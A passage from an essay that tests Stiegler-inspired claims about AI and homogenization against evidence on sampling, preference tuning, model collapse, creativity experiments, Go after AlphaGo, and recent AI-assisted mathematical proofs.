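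Longo, in *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*, a chapter for a volume that Alombert co-edited, regards the randomness as a kind of trick. Without it, he points out, an unchanged machine would always give the same answer to the same question, and the producers added chance to make people believe that the machine was creative. His example of real invention is a jazz singer who dares to change a few notes of a standard in front of an audience. She has something to lose, and he thinks that her sense of risk shapes what she sings. Random drawing involves no such risk, but Longo overlooks a more ordinary reason for using it. The model has learned a set of probabilities, and a program that always picks the most probable word ignores most of that information.

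### Ross on hearing a record twice

The point about the randomizer comes from an article that Alombert and Longo published in *L'Humanité* in 2023. In *Too Soon / Too Late*, a memorial lecture on the third anniversary of Stiegler's death, Ross (2023) reports it alongside two rival views. The philosopher Catherine Malabou had changed her mind and now saw "a creative dimension" in machine learning, for instance in new moves at Go. Yuk Hui classed ChatGPT as a recursive machine, in his sense of the term, and held that it does more than match patterns.

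Ross's own argument begins with sound recording. The gramophone let people hear exactly the same thing twice, and they discovered that the second hearing was different. As with the reread lecture notes, the difference came from a change in the listener's memory, not from any added randomness. Stiegler's early name for such a memory was the "idiotext", which he described as written at the same time as it is read. Sometimes what a listener hears revives a long-forgotten expectation in a form she could not have foreseen, so it surprises her yet seems to be what she was waiting for. Ross calls this recurrence. He would "hazard" that it has nothing to do with a computer's recursion, because a program receives data in a format that someone fixed beforehand, while a person brings expectations to what she hears and partly produces it. Even her aims in life may change in the process.

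Ross's objection does not depend on probability. It would apply however varied a model's writing was, so no measurement of that writing can settle the matter.

The comparison with machines is less one-sided than Ross suggests. His account fits a chatbot in use, because its weights normally stay fixed and processing a poem doesn't change them. During training, however, every passage changes the weights, and the size and direction of the change depend on what the weights already are. A passage therefore changes the model differently the second time than it did the first, even without a randomizer. In this narrow sense, the model's memory is also written as it is read. A fixed format is no great obstacle to the comparison either, since human ears also accept only a certain range of frequencies. Training clearly lacks desire, which Ross puts at the centre of Stiegler's work, but the example of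 the swim bladder is as much a difficulty for Ross here as it was for Stiegler.

### What tuning does

A model trained only to predict makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore tune it. In the classic method they ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements as a numerical reward, and adjust the language model to earn more reward. A penalty stops it from moving too far from where it began. The best compromise between the two has a simple form:

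new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward depended only on quality, equally good answers would keep their old proportions. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias": the people who judge the answers tend to prefer familiar text. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues worked out the consequence in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). Suppose the judges' taste adds a bonus of α times the natural logarithm of the old probability. For equally good answers, the formula then gives

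new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, tuning squares the probabilities, so 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The judges' mild preference for the familiar has exactly the same effect as halving the temperature, except that the change is now in the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* accordingly locates the problem in the data as well as the algorithm. The averaging that Alombert complains of does take place, but much of it happens when people rate answers.

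Experiments support the claim that tuning narrows a model's output. In a paper first released in 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models trained on example answers with models tuned by reinforcement learning on human preferences. The models tuned by reinforcement learning handled unfamiliar inputs better but gave much less varied answers.

For mathematics and programming, developers now also use reinforcement learning with a reward that a program can check, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. No rater's taste enters here, and the output narrows all the same. Take a problem that the model solves by method A in half of its attempts and by method B in 30%, and gets wrong in the other 20%. The average reward is 0.8. In the simplest version of the training rule, the push that each kind of attempt receives is its probability times the difference between its reward and the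 average:

- Method A gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10.
- Method B gets 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06.
- Wrong attempts get 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16.

Methods A and B are equally correct, but training reinforces A more because it comes up more often. With enough training, B would disappear.

Ganqu Cui and colleagues measured this in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Without intervention, the entropy of the models' choices dropped sharply early in training, and performance levelled off as it did. They fitted the relation with R = −a·e^H + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and task. As H approaches zero, R approaches its ceiling of b − a. In effect, the model gives up variety to get more answers right, and it stops improving when no variety is left. Developers therefore have a strong reason of their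 own to preserve improbable choices during training.

*PRISM* (2026), a paper on making models sample more diversely, lists some methods for doing so. Some reward rare outcomes, some reward variety in words or meaning, and others count what the model has already tried. All of these methods are further calculations. More variety isn't always better. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a model with very high entropy gives random and unhelpful answers.

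Reinforcement learning also makes step 1 less accurate. The model learns from its own scored attempts, many of which no person ever wrote down, so its probabilities no longer come only from the traces that people left.

### Fifty metaphors about time

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models' answers vary. The study collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. A separate program converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two embeddings that point in exactly the same direction have a similarity of 1. For the 25 models that the paper presents in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

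Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers formed two groups on a two-dimensional plot. The larger group described time as a river, and the smaller described it as a weaver.

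*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that these results are weaker evidence of sameness than they seem. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher, because they share a topic, format and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains after the correction.

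They also repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. There were also many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Much of this variety came from models that gave several metaphors in one answer. Among the newer models' answers that gave only one metaphor, the variety was equivalent to only 1.86 equally common ideas. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

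Both teams used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which discards up to a tenth of the probability at every word, so they cut off part of the tail before measuring it.

Whether 80% is too much depends on what people would write, and neither team knows. The river is an old metaphor for time, and a model that matched human habits might well use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small online pilot, but dropped them because they suspected that a majority came from language models. Some evidence comes from the benchmark *NoveltyBench* (2025), for which Yiming Zhang and colleagues tested 20 leading models and found them significantly less varied than human writers. The larger models in a family were often less varied than the smaller ones. This comparison may be unfair, because it compares one model with several people who have different pasts, and a single person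 asked for 50 metaphors would repeat herself too. But it is the relevant comparison for a culture in which many people consult the same model.

Changing the request removes much of the narrowing. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, telling the models that they were poets known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in, from 43.7 to 120.2. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could explain, so part of the new variety may be in the wording.

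In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and their co-authors asked a model for several answers with a probability for each, then drew one from that list. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports better results from a plain request for all the answers. In its tests on simple questions, with GPT-4o giving up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized prompt. In both studies, the rarer answers were still in the model, and a user could get them by asking for a list.

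### Training on generated text

Finally, Alombert argues that if generated text fills the internet, new models will learn from it and calculate on content that was already probable. Lemoine calls this uniformity squared and compares it to a field that farmers have ploughed and harvested until nothing grows. Alombert agrees and cites a paper in *Nature*.

The mechanism, known as model collapse, shows up in a very small example. Take 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve under which those numbers are most probable. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve, fit again, and carry on. The fitted variance, which measures how wide the curve is, comes out slightly too small, because it measures the numbers' distance from their own average, and they always lie a little closer to that than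 to the true centre. With 100 numbers, each round multiplies the expected variance by 99/100. After 100 rounds,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 37% of the variance is left. That is the average over many such chains, and a few lucky ones pull it up. A typical chain ends with only about 13%.

Rare words are lost in the same way. If a word makes up one thousandth of a text, a sample of 3,000 words has about a one-in-twenty chance of missing it. A model that only counted words would then give it a probability of zero, and no later generation could bring it back.

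In the *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this several times. The rare parts of the distribution disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original articles in every round.

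Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues followed this up in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They kept all the original training data and added each generation's output to it, instead of replacing it. Errors then stayed below a fixed limit however many rounds they ran. The bell curve example shows why. If each round adds 100 new numbers and the next fit uses all the numbers so far, round k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100k²). The losses shrink so fast that the variance never falls below 98% of its starting value, so the collapse in this example came from throwing the old numbers away.

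Researchers have since argued about which situation the real world resembles. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that in some mathematical settings, even 1% synthetic data can prevent a model from improving as its training set grows. In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and other co-authors counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research, some of which conflict. They concluded that the most dramatic forecasts assume practices that developers don't follow, such as deleting their old data. Developers can also filter generated text before they train on it. Catastrophic collapse now looks avoidable, though a slower loss of quality remains possible.

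Keeping the archive solves only part of Alombert's problem, because it stops a model from losing the expressions of 2020 but can't supply those of 2030. If people wrote less because machines wrote more, a model could produce every old rare expression at its proper rate and still fall behind, as the translation program would if all its translators stopped work.

### What is left of step 1

Step 1 describes the first stage of training well and reinforcement learning rather badly. Prediction preserves rare expressions roughly as often as they occur, so calculation does not remove the improbable merely by working with probabilities. Rare expressions are lost through low temperatures, sampling that cuts off the tail of the distribution, raters who like the familiar, rewards that favour the more common of two right answers, and training sets from which someone has deleted the originals. Developers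 chose all of these, often for good reasons, since most people who ask a chatbot a practical question do not want a singular reply.

Alombert comes close to saying this herself. In her *La Vie des idées* essay on collective AI, she writes that the toxic effects are not intrinsic to digital writing and blames the near-monopolies that develop the technology. That diagnosis fits the evidence much better than her account of the mechanism. It also implies that the narrowing is a tendency of particular products, which a different company or a public institution could build differently, and not a property of calculation itself.

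A model that gives "teacher" a 20% chance has only preserved a metaphor that somebody already wrote. But it also gives some probability to sentences that nobody has written, because every word has some chance of coming next unless a cut-off removes the unlikely ones. Next-word prediction doesn't show whether any of those sentences are worth having.

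## Do people who use AI systems become more alike in what they produce?

Step 6 of the argument is that generalized calculation destroys the human capacity for noesis. This is a claim about the people who use a language model, who can stop inventing expressions of their own even if the model preserves rare ones. Stiegler never said what evidence would settle it, but it would be supported if people who use AI produced work that varied less from one person to another, or if they did worse without it than they did before they started using it. It would also be supported if a field opened up fewer new directions, even if everyone in it published more.

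Researchers have measured all of these, but none of them is noesis itself. Even if everyone in a town writes similar birthday poems, one of them may still be a great poet.

### Stories, toys and metaphors

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They offered some writers one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, others up to five, and the rest none. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they seemed. Writers who had done badly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

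Doshi and Hauser measured sameness by turning each story into an embedding and comparing it with the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI-generated idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The unaided stories are a fair baseline because people wrote them for the same task.

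Some later experiments found much larger effects. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea produced without help was unique, while 94% of those produced with ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine people using ChatGPT independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

In another experiment in their review, each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but ideas from different people were more alike with ChatGPT. As with the two towns and their words for a bread roll, an idea then carries less information about who had it, so Stiegler could fairly call the effect entropic.

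Whether AI makes people's work more alike seems to depend on when they use it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors alone, started from a model's ideas, or had a model refine their own. Non-native speakers contributed more variety than native speakers, especially when they thought up their metaphors in their first language. Starting from the model's ideas made everyone's metaphors more alike, and the non-native speakers' advantage was no longer detectable. Having the model refine people's own ideas preserved both the variety and the advantage.

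However, starting from the model's ideas generally raised individual writers' ratings. Each writer therefore has a reason to use those ideas, even though doing so makes the group's work less varied.

The size of these effects is hard to generalize. The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found that AI tends to reduce the diversity of ideas, but the studies' results for individual creativity varied widely, and chance accounts for less than a fifth of that variation. Youngblood and colleagues add that most experiments pool work by people who never saw what the others produced.

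When people and models pass work to one another, they can produce more varied work than models alone. In one experiment, members of a network repeatedly chose a neighbour's story and rewrote it. AI-only networks began with the most varied stories, but networks that included both people and AI agents later produced more varied ones. The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and plot lines that later writers could build on.

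### Working without the tool

For doctors, a loss of skill could matter more than a loss of variety. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced software that points out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

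The result is worrying because these were experienced doctors and the change took only months. But the patients in the two periods may have differed, and the clinics performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth is also a task for what Stiegler calls the understanding, so the study supports his account of proletarianization better than his claim about reason.

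A randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey gives stronger evidence about people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Students who practised mathematics with a tool much like ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better on the practice problems than students without a tool, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Other students used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and held back the answer. They did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without a tool.

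People can also pick up a machine's mistakes. Youngblood and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who had worked with a systematically biased classifier kept making its errors after they lost access to it.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players are not allowed to consult a program during a tournament game, so their games show what they can do without one. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million of their moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021.

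The researchers measured quality with KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. For each position, KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after the move it would have chosen. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player scores 97. Average quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

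To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in their database contained. They subtracted the number of that move from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scores 50. Playing a new sequence early gets harder every year as the record of past games grows, so the scores had been falling, but they jumped after 2016.

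The new moves also got better. The table gives the average quality of moves, in percentage points of winning chance, compared with familiar moves before AlphaGo. I calculated these averages from the coefficients in the paper.

| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, trying something new cost a player about 0.61 points on average. Afterwards it cost only about 0.09.

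Memorizing the machines' moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but it clearly doesn't explain all of it. When Shin and colleagues set aside the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had already departed from the recorded games by move 21. Shin and colleagues then added 600,000 moves by a program playing against itself to the record from before AlphaGo, so that copying one of those moves would no longer count as new. The jump in novelty hardly changed.

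This is the best evidence against step 6, but it has two limits. KataGo is closely related to the programs that players train with. The players also found better moves without changing what counts as a good move, since winning at Go means the same thing as it did in 1950.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. It counted corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. The most popular pattern of the AI era was almost unknown before 2017, when players first got access to a superhuman program, and soon accounted for 18.7% of the total. But play also became more concentrated, with the four most common patterns together rising from between 8% and 13% of the total to 37%.

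Choi and colleagues also measured concentration the way economists do for markets, by adding up the squares of all the patterns' shares. The total rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from about 200 equally popular patterns to 20. The best players converged even more than the weakest professionals did.

So players' moves became newer and more alike at the same time. Youngblood and colleagues explain this by distinguishing novelty, which is how far a work departs from earlier ones, from diversity, which is how much the works in a group differ from one another. Dick Fosbury won the Olympic high jump in 1968 by going over the bar backwards, and before long most of the best jumpers did the same. His technique was new and better, and it made high jumpers more alike even though no computers were involved.

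Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly. However, he counted only the first two moves of each game, so he could have missed new corner patterns that start with two familiar moves. He links the recent decline in variety to a shift from many small groups of players competing among themselves to a few large ones. Youngblood and colleagues note that this shift began before superhuman programs existed.

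*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "tension", roughly how much a single move can affect stones in other parts of the board. Tension in professional games started to rise after 2008, when Go programs were improving but still lost to professionals. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its old level. Modern players seem to leave more fights unresolved than earlier players did. Professionals now manage this added tension while playing better, though tension is not good in itself, since random moves produce even more of it.

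*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), by Riedl and Bogert, found that chess players' openings on an online platform also became less varied after changes to its AI feedback. The study used unrelated changes to the platform as a comparison. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts its sample at 52,000 players.

### The range of scientific topics

Scientists have no equivalent of a win rate, and they can choose their own questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI, and it found 310,957, or 0.75%. "AI" here mostly means older machine learning methods, and the results for language models are only preliminary.

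Hao and colleagues found that researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Selection may explain part of these differences, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared people with similar early careers, but they accept that they cannot fully establish the cause.

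To measure the range of topics, they converted papers into embeddings, drew samples, and calculated how widely each sample spread. Samples of AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than samples of the others. This compares two sets of papers, not science before and after AI, although the abstract describes the result as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, which is too few to have narrowed science as a whole by much. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, might also cluster together, partly because they use the same words.

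Hao and colleagues also found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, so scientists may neglect questions with little data, such as how something first began. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds". Stiegler thought that an insight becomes knowledge when other people take it up and dispute it, and this seems to happen less in these groups. Yet the papers that cited an AI paper covered slightly more ground than those that cited other papers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI leads research into dead ends.

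### Too many papers and worried mathematicians

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before journals review them, limited everyone to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap and says the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

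The limit applies to whoever submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science on record to the time volunteers can spare rather than to how much science people are doing.

These figures show that checking papers has become a bottleneck, not that scientists have fewer good ideas or that their ideas are more alike. Youngblood and colleagues report that new book releases on Amazon roughly tripled as authors took up AI, and average quality fell. But there were also more moderately good books, and economists estimated that the total value to readers rose by about 7%. Something similar could be true of papers, if readers can still find the good ones.

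Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and related fields at nearly 60 institutions for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. AI had recently produced a series of major results in their field.

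Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They spread it through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The 69.9% who reported a lower chance of staying would include someone who went from 90% to 85%, so the figure is not a count of resignations. The survey also didn't measure whether mathematicians are losing skill or thinking more alike.

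It does point to another way a field could lose knowledge. One respondent's first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed. AI could probably do them now, but the work gave the respondent a project, an education and a mentor. If students no longer get such tasks, the field could run short of people who understand its results, even if no mathematician forgets anything. Hao and colleagues found a possible sign of this in the natural sciences, where teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 for other teams.

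### When do people become more alike?

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for covering only a few fixed set-ups and mostly showing that a loss of diversity is possible. Any general rule is therefore tentative, but the cases differ in some ways that probably matter.

People's work becomes more alike when a model supplies the initial idea, and less so when it works on an idea they already have. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites a research synthesis that also found the narrowing depends on when AI enters the creative process. Whether everyone consults the same source matters too. Models that take on different personas can reduce the sameness, according to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025).

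A shared goal also makes people's work more alike. Choi and colleagues suggest that Go players converged because the programs offer a single measure of quality, the chance of winning. Most Go players will happily accept this convergence if it comes with better moves, but it would be less welcome in fiction, where few readers want everyone to write the single best story.

### Poison, remedy and refutation

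Stiegler could accept every result so far. He thought the same artefact can be poison or remedy, so he could call ChatGPT a poison for the students who got answers and a remedy for those who got hints. But if he could say this whatever the results were, they don't support him either. Almost any tool can help or harm the people who use it, and they also need to know how much use, and what kind, does harm.

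Stiegler's account of protention suggests, although he never said so, that a tool may do harm when it supplies an expectation before people have formed their own, and may help when it responds to what they have already thought. The experiments with metaphors and with Turkish students fit this idea well.

In another experiment that Youngblood and colleagues describe, however, AI gave people an option that they would almost certainly have missed. Researchers placed three AI agents in the first generation of a chain of people who learned a task from their predecessors. The agents had found a counterintuitive strategy that only one person in 600 discovered alone. People received it before they had any expectation of their own and copied it, and it survived through four further generations made up only of humans. Go players learned from programs in much the same way.

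Stiegler might answer that Go players still interpret what the programs show them. Beheim mentions that strong players usually go over a game together afterward to discuss how well each strategy worked. That seems a good explanation of why they improved, but it makes step 6 much weaker. Calculation would then destroy people's ability to think only where it also ended conversations like these. Go players have kept having them through a decade of daily work with machines that beat them.

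## Have trained models produced anything exceptional?

Go players improved by learning from programs, so the programs had found moves that the players had missed. This does not settle whether finding them amounts to thought in Stiegler's sense. Step 5 of his argument is that scaling up calculation does not yield noesis. By December 2026, trained models had helped settle several of the most famous open questions in mathematics, which makes step 5 much easier to test than it was in his lifetime.

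### Three tests

Stiegler never said how anyone would recognize an exceptional result, but his writing suggests some tests. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he writes that a system that is closing needs a change that "by itself the system cannot calculate". He calls the making of new categories "categorial invention" and adds that peers need to recognize these categories. So an exceptional result would have to be improbable to people who knew the field, be certified by competent peers, and change the concepts used in the field.

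Surprise is the trickiest of these, because people can be surprised by an answer, by its date or by the route to it. Mathematicians may expect a conjecture to be proved eventually and still be surprised by when or how it happens. The route matters most for Stiegler, since the incalculable concerns possibilities that nobody had listed, and anyone can list in advance the possibilities that a proof will or won't arrive this year.

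### Getting past the likely answer

A model's first answer tends to be a likely one. To get an unlikely one, developers let the model try many times and check every try. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a one-in-a-million success rate, a million tries succeed at least once with probability 0.63, and ten million with probability 0.99995.

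Those ten million tries contain about ten successes, which a checker has to pick out. If the checker recognizes every right answer but also passes one wrong answer in 10,000, it will pass about 1,000 wrong answers along with the ten right ones. This kind of search therefore works best where the checker is almost never wrong, as in Go, where the rules determine who has won.

Checking a proof in parts also helps. Suppose a proof needs 20 unusual steps and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each. A program that sampled whole proofs would need about 10²⁰ tries. If it could check each step before going on, it would need about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. Mathematicians already divide long proofs into lemmas, smaller statements with proofs of their own, and a program can check those one at a time.

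Developers can then train the model on the tries that passed. If this raises the success rate to one in 10,000, the next 100,000 tries are about as likely to include a success as the earlier ten million were. So a model's probabilities describe what it would write on a single try, and are a much weaker guide to what a search using it will find. But more tries don't help if the success rate is zero. And if all the tries share a blind spot, they are not independent, and the formula greatly overestimates the chance of success.

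AlphaGo worked roughly this way in its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol. A network trained on human games gave AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game about a one-in-10,000 chance of being a human player's choice. The program looked ahead, rated the move highly, played it and won the game. Lee won the fourth game with a move to which AlphaGo had given similar odds, so rarity alone did not distinguish his play from the program's.

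DeepMind applied the idea to mathematics with FunSearch in 2023. A language model wrote short programs, another program scored them, and the best went back into the model's instructions as examples to improve on. One of its problems resembles the card game Set, where players look for matching triples among cards with four features. A player can lay out at most 20 cards without a matching triple. For cards with eight features, the largest known layout had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used a similar method in 2025 to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required. Both results improved on earlier records by measures that already existed.

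In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described the next stage of AI in mathematics as "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks". A month later, one such attempt produced a major result.

### Points at distance one

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, a suitably scaled square grid has somewhat more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements that do much better than the grid.

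The answer contradicted the conjecture, so it surprised people more than a long-expected proof would have. The method was surprising too. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by Physics World, that the model brought "unexpected, sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory" to an elementary question in geometry. OpenAI has an interest in praising its own model, but the number theorist Arul Shankar, whom it also quoted, concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

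The ideas from number theory that the model used already existed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running column on AI and mathematics, reports that the Fields medalist Tim Gowers said the model had drawn on highly non-trivial mathematics by humans. He still thought no human should get the credit for the solution. That seems right, since human mathematicians also depend on their predecessors.

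The unit distance result linked two areas that people had kept apart. Tao considers such links valuable in themselves. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes him as saying that mathematicians prize certain problems because a solution should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. However, the result did not add a new kind of object to the field's categories, as Euclid did with a line that has no thickness.

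### An exotic sphere

Topologists consider two spaces the same if their points can be matched continuously. A stricter standard requires the matching to be smooth as well, meaning that smooth curves in one space always correspond to smooth curves in the other. In 1956 John Milnor found seven-dimensional spaces that match the ordinary seven-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Spaces like these are called exotic spheres. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that no exotic spheres exist in dimension four.

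An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that one exotic sphere is enough to disprove it, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many.

OpenAI gave two proofs. One of them, as Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains with delight, uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The construction goes roughly like this:

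1. Put a surface inside a four-dimensional space and cut out a few small balls, so that the surface meets the edge of each ball in a link, meaning one or more closed loops that may be knotted together.
2. Label each link with an element of its Khovanov homology, a collection of vector spaces that Mikhail Khovanov's theory attaches to every link.
3. Count two of these labelled surfaces as equal if the rules of the theory turn one into the other.
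4. Allow sums and multiples of them. The result is a vector space that depends only on the smooth structure of the original space.

For the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, this vector space has one dimension, so any two labelled surfaces are multiples of each other. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, a report for a Chinese technology site, describes how the model's papers build surfaces from pairs of parallel tori (the surfaces of doughnuts) with opposite orientations. The corresponding elements are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. A one-dimensional space cannot contain two such elements, so the new spheres cannot be ordinary ones.

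People contributed the question, the notion of an exotic sphere and the tool that tells the spheres apart. They had also tried this approach in 2010, when Morrison, Walker, Michael Freedman and Robert Gompf published a computer search for a counterexample that used a quantity derived from Khovanov homology, and found none. The result is therefore not very surprising, except for its date, and nothing in Morrison's account suggests that the lasagna proof needed a new concept. The second proof, which counts solutions to equations for non-abelian monopoles, may contain a new concept. The six papers run to about 465 pages, and specialists have only started working through them.

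### The Riemann hypothesis

The prime numbers are completely determined, yet they are spread out much as if by chance. If each whole number x above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln x, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate for primes up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

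On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs. There is no ordinary paper, but Alpöge published a short note on how the proof came about.

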